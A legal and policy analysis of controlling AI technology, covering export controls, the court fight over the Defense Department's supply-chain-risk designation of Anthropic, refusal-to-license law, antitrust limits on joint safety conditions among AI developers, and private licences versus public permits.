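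US export controls can apply to AI developers' unpublished software and data, and showing a controlled item to a foreign national inside the United States can count as an export. But the rules generally don't cover software that its owner publishes without restrictions, so they are a poor way to stop a developer from releasing a model's weights to everyone.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

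The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, threatened Anthropic over two restrictions in the company's usage policy. The department had been using Claude Gov, a version of Anthropic's model for national-security customers, since March 2025. The terms for Claude Gov allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

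That autumn the department asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. It argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that existing law hadn't anticipated the surveillance that AI makes possible. According to the summary in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, the department's position was that it, not a private company, had to decide what its AI tools could safely do.

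On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to agree. He said that otherwise he would designate the company a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) points out that these threats were hard to reconcile, since one implied that Anthropic was essential to national security and the other that it was a danger to it.

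Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology, with up to six months for agencies such as the Defense Department to phase it out. Hegseth announced that military contractors could do no business with Anthropic at all, even if it had nothing to do with the military. On 3 March he formally designated the company a supply chain risk under two procurement laws. Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts, which reached opposite results:

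| | Federal district court in California, 27 August 2026 | Federal appeals court in Washington (D.C. Circuit), 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Law at issue | Section 3252 of title 10 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| Does the supplier have to intend harm? | Yes, the law is about sabotage and subversion by an adversary | No, a reasonable fear of what the supplier might do is enough |
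| Why did the department act? | To punish Anthropic for criticising the government | Because Anthropic refused a contract term that the department considered essential |
| Was the process fair? | No, Anthropic should have had a chance to respond beforehand | Yes, the department gave prompt notice and then a chance to object |
| Outcome | Anthropic won on most of its claims | The department can exclude Anthropic's products from its contracts |

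The rulings are compatible on one important legal point. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the appeals court didn't dispute that the law in the California case requires a bad motive, or that Anthropic had none. It read the law in its own case differently, over a dissent. But the courts disagreed about why the Department of War had acted.

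The two courts also drew different conclusions from Claude's technical design. The California court found that Anthropic couldn't see the department's prompts, change a deployed model or shut it down. The usage restrictions were only contractual, and the department could test each new model before using it. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the appeals court was more concerned that Anthropic trained the models and could in theory influence them through updates. This concern has some basis, because tests can miss behaviour that appears only in rare situations. But it applies to any developer's model, and the department conceded in California that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than other models whose workings are hard to inspect.

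The department has a case even if Anthropic isn't malicious. Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that the California court gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a supplier of critical AI reserves control over lawful military uses. A commander could discover during an operation that the supplier interprets a term differently. On the other side, MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that 17 former national security officials told the appeals court that no company could keep its safety commitments if any safeguard the department disliked could lead to a designation. The department could have met Thayer's concern by choosing another supplier, which the California court said it was free to do, without barring contractors from unrelated business with Anthropic.

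In April, the appeals court refused to suspend the designation, and its September ruling left the designation in place. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably agree to a rehearing, because it had reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018.

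For now, the Pentagon can remove Claude from its systems and keep contractors from using it on Pentagon work. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) notes that the appeals ruling doesn't bar Anthropic from the rest of the federal government. In October, Steptoe reported that the Pentagon still hadn't posted the formal exclusion order it needed to apply the ban broadly.

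Anthropic kept its restrictions, but they limited only what the department could do with Claude. Hegseth told the company that he had many other suppliers, and OpenAI announced its own deal with the department within hours of the break. A supplier with close competitors may not be able to prevent a use by refusing it. If Anthropic had been the only supplier, its refusal would have mattered more, but the government would also have had a stronger reason to use the Defense Production Act. Exclusive control of an important technique therefore gives the owner more bargaining power over a government, but also makes the government more likely to override the owner's restrictions.

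### When an owner can refuse to license

Private companies usually can't override an owner's refusal. In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), the US Supreme Court confirmed that even a monopolist generally has no duty to help its competitors. Appeals courts have disagreed slightly about patents. In a 2000 case about Xerox, the Federal Circuit allowed an owner to refuse to sell or license patented parts unless it was also doing something unlawful, such as bringing sham lawsuits. The Ninth Circuit had been a little stricter in a 1997 case about Kodak, letting challengers show that the owner's stated aim of protecting intellectual property was a pretext.

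European Union law can more readily require a dominant company to share its technology, but only in exceptional circumstances. The technology must be indispensable to competitors, and the refusal to share it must threaten to eliminate effective competition and hold back a new product that customers want. The owner can still offer an objective justification for refusing, which might include safety. In 2007 an EU court upheld an order for Microsoft to give competitors secret technical information that their servers needed to work with Windows. Competition law can therefore force a company to disclose trade secrets, which a compulsory patent licence can't do. But an AI developer with several close competitors probably couldn't be forced to share under this test.

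The EU can also object when a dominant company acquires an exclusive licence. In the 1980s a British public body gave a small company, Liquipak, an exclusive licence to a new way of sterilising milk cartons. Tetra Pak, which dominated the market for cartons that keep milk fresh without refrigeration, acquired the licence by buying Liquipak. An EU court held in 1990 that acquiring this exclusivity was an abuse because it hindered a competitor from entering the market, although Tetra Pak had already given the exclusivity up. If a dominant AI developer bought the university's exclusive licensee, a competitor could make a similar complaint even if the university had no change-of-control clause.

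Most exclusive licences are easier to defend. The EU's 2014 regulation on technology licences covered patents, know-how and software copyright, and exempted many agreements automatically. The exemption was available to competitors with a combined market share of up to 20 per cent, and to companies that didn't compete with each other if each had up to 30 per cent. The university sells no agents, so its exclusive licence to a developer with 25 per cent of the market would probably have qualified. A licence to a developer with 40 per cent would have needed an individual assessment. The regulation did not exempt price-fixing or agreements in which competitors divided a market by granting each other exclusive licences.

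That regulation expired on 30 April 2026. The European Commission's draft replacement, published in September 2025, kept its basic approach and market-share limits but changed how the limits apply to technologies that aren't yet on the market. This matters for early AI research, where nobody has sales from which to calculate a share. The draft guidelines also covered data licences and groups of companies that negotiate licences together.

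### When rivals set safety conditions together

A university can normally decide by itself to license only developers that pass a safety test. The legal risk is greater if competing developers agree to withhold a technique from a company that fails such a test. US law can treat this as a group boycott, and European law could too. The patent pools with ethical conditions that Calvin and Leung proposed would face the same risk.

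There is a good argument for allowing such agreements. If proper testing delays each new agent by a month, a developer that tests alone may lose customers to competitors that don't. All of them may then skip the tests, even if each would prefer that everyone did them. A joint condition removes that disadvantage. It can also give customers a standard they understand and let small developers rely on a shared test instead of designing their own.

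Established companies can choose tests that keep competitors out. If an audit costs $5 million, a developer with $10 billion in revenue spends 0.05 per cent of its revenue on the audit, while a start-up with $20 million in revenue spends 25 per cent. The large developers might benefit from this difference even if they sincerely believe in the audit.

Two US Supreme Court cases show that antitrust law can apply when companies use private product standards to exclude competitors. In *Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas* (1961), a manufacturer alleged that a gas industry association had refused to approve its burner after arbitrary tests influenced by the manufacturer's competitors, and that gas companies then wouldn't supply gas for it. The Court let the boycott claim proceed. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), steel companies wanted to keep plastic electrical conduit out of a widely used safety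 code. They recruited 230 people to join the association that wrote the code and vote against plastic, and won by 394 votes to 390. The Court refused to give them antitrust immunity.

A real safety concern isn't a complete defence under competition law. American engineers once defended an ethical rule against competing on price by arguing that cheap engineering could be dangerous. The Supreme Court rejected that defence in 1978 because it amounted to claiming that competition itself was unreasonable. An agreement to test AI agents for unauthorised actions would be easier to defend than an agreement to release fewer of them, because testing targets a specific danger while a release limit directly restricts output.

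Courts also consider whether the group controls something that competitors need. Under *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* (1985), expelling a company from a cooperative isn't automatically illegal if the group has neither market power nor exclusive access to something essential. A group of small developers could therefore impose conditions with less legal risk than a group that controlled the only reliable way to keep agents within their permissions.

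Developers could reduce the legal risk by having an independent body publish the test, apply it equally and hear appeals, while keeping prices and launch plans out of the discussions. They could also ask for government approval. The memo on existing authorities explains that the Defense Production Act gives companies an antitrust defence for actions taken under voluntary agreements approved by the president. Developers might use such an agreement to share information about dangerous capabilities, adopt common standards or set a pace for larger training runs. The government would share responsibility for the agreement, but could also favour developers it liked.

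### Private licences and public permission

A government could avoid some of these problems by requiring developers to get permission before deploying certain systems. In the United States this would almost certainly need new legislation, according to *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*. Patent licences and public permits would differ in several ways:

| | Private licence | Public permit |
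|---|---|---|
| Accountability | The owner usually doesn't have to explain a refusal, and the terms may be secret | The regulator normally has to give reasons, and a court can review them |
| Reach | Companies that need the technique, in countries where the owner has rights | Any developer covered by the law that deploys there, whatever technique it uses |
| Speed | The owner can set terms in weeks, but enforcing them may take years | The law may take years to pass, but a regulator can then stop a deployment before it starts |

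The strongest argument for permits is that they can cover developers a licence would miss. A careless developer can avoid the university's licence by using a different method, but it still needs a permit if the law covers every agent with access to bank accounts. The regulator also doesn't have to prove how the developer trained the agent. But it still needs a useful test, and permits can protect large companies from competition if applying is expensive.

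Government control is more accountable than private control, but only to a limited extent. In the Anthropic dispute, the California court could examine the government's reasons, and found that they consisted of a four-page memorandum written after Hegseth had announced his decision. If the university refused a licence, nobody outside it could demand even that much explanation. But the appeals court deferred more to the government, and Anthropic was still trying to overturn the designation eight months after it took effect.

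Until there is a law, private licences have the advantage of speed. The university could require safety tests in its next contract, whereas a proposed US rule on table saws failed after more than 20 years. It could also have the testing requirement end if a public permit system later covers the same risk, so that developers wouldn't have to pass two versions of the same test.

Public permits may not cover the government's own most dangerous uses. The EU's AI Act, for example, excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. In those areas, a supplier's contract may be one of the few limits beyond general law, as Anthropic's two restrictions were. But the government can look for another supplier.
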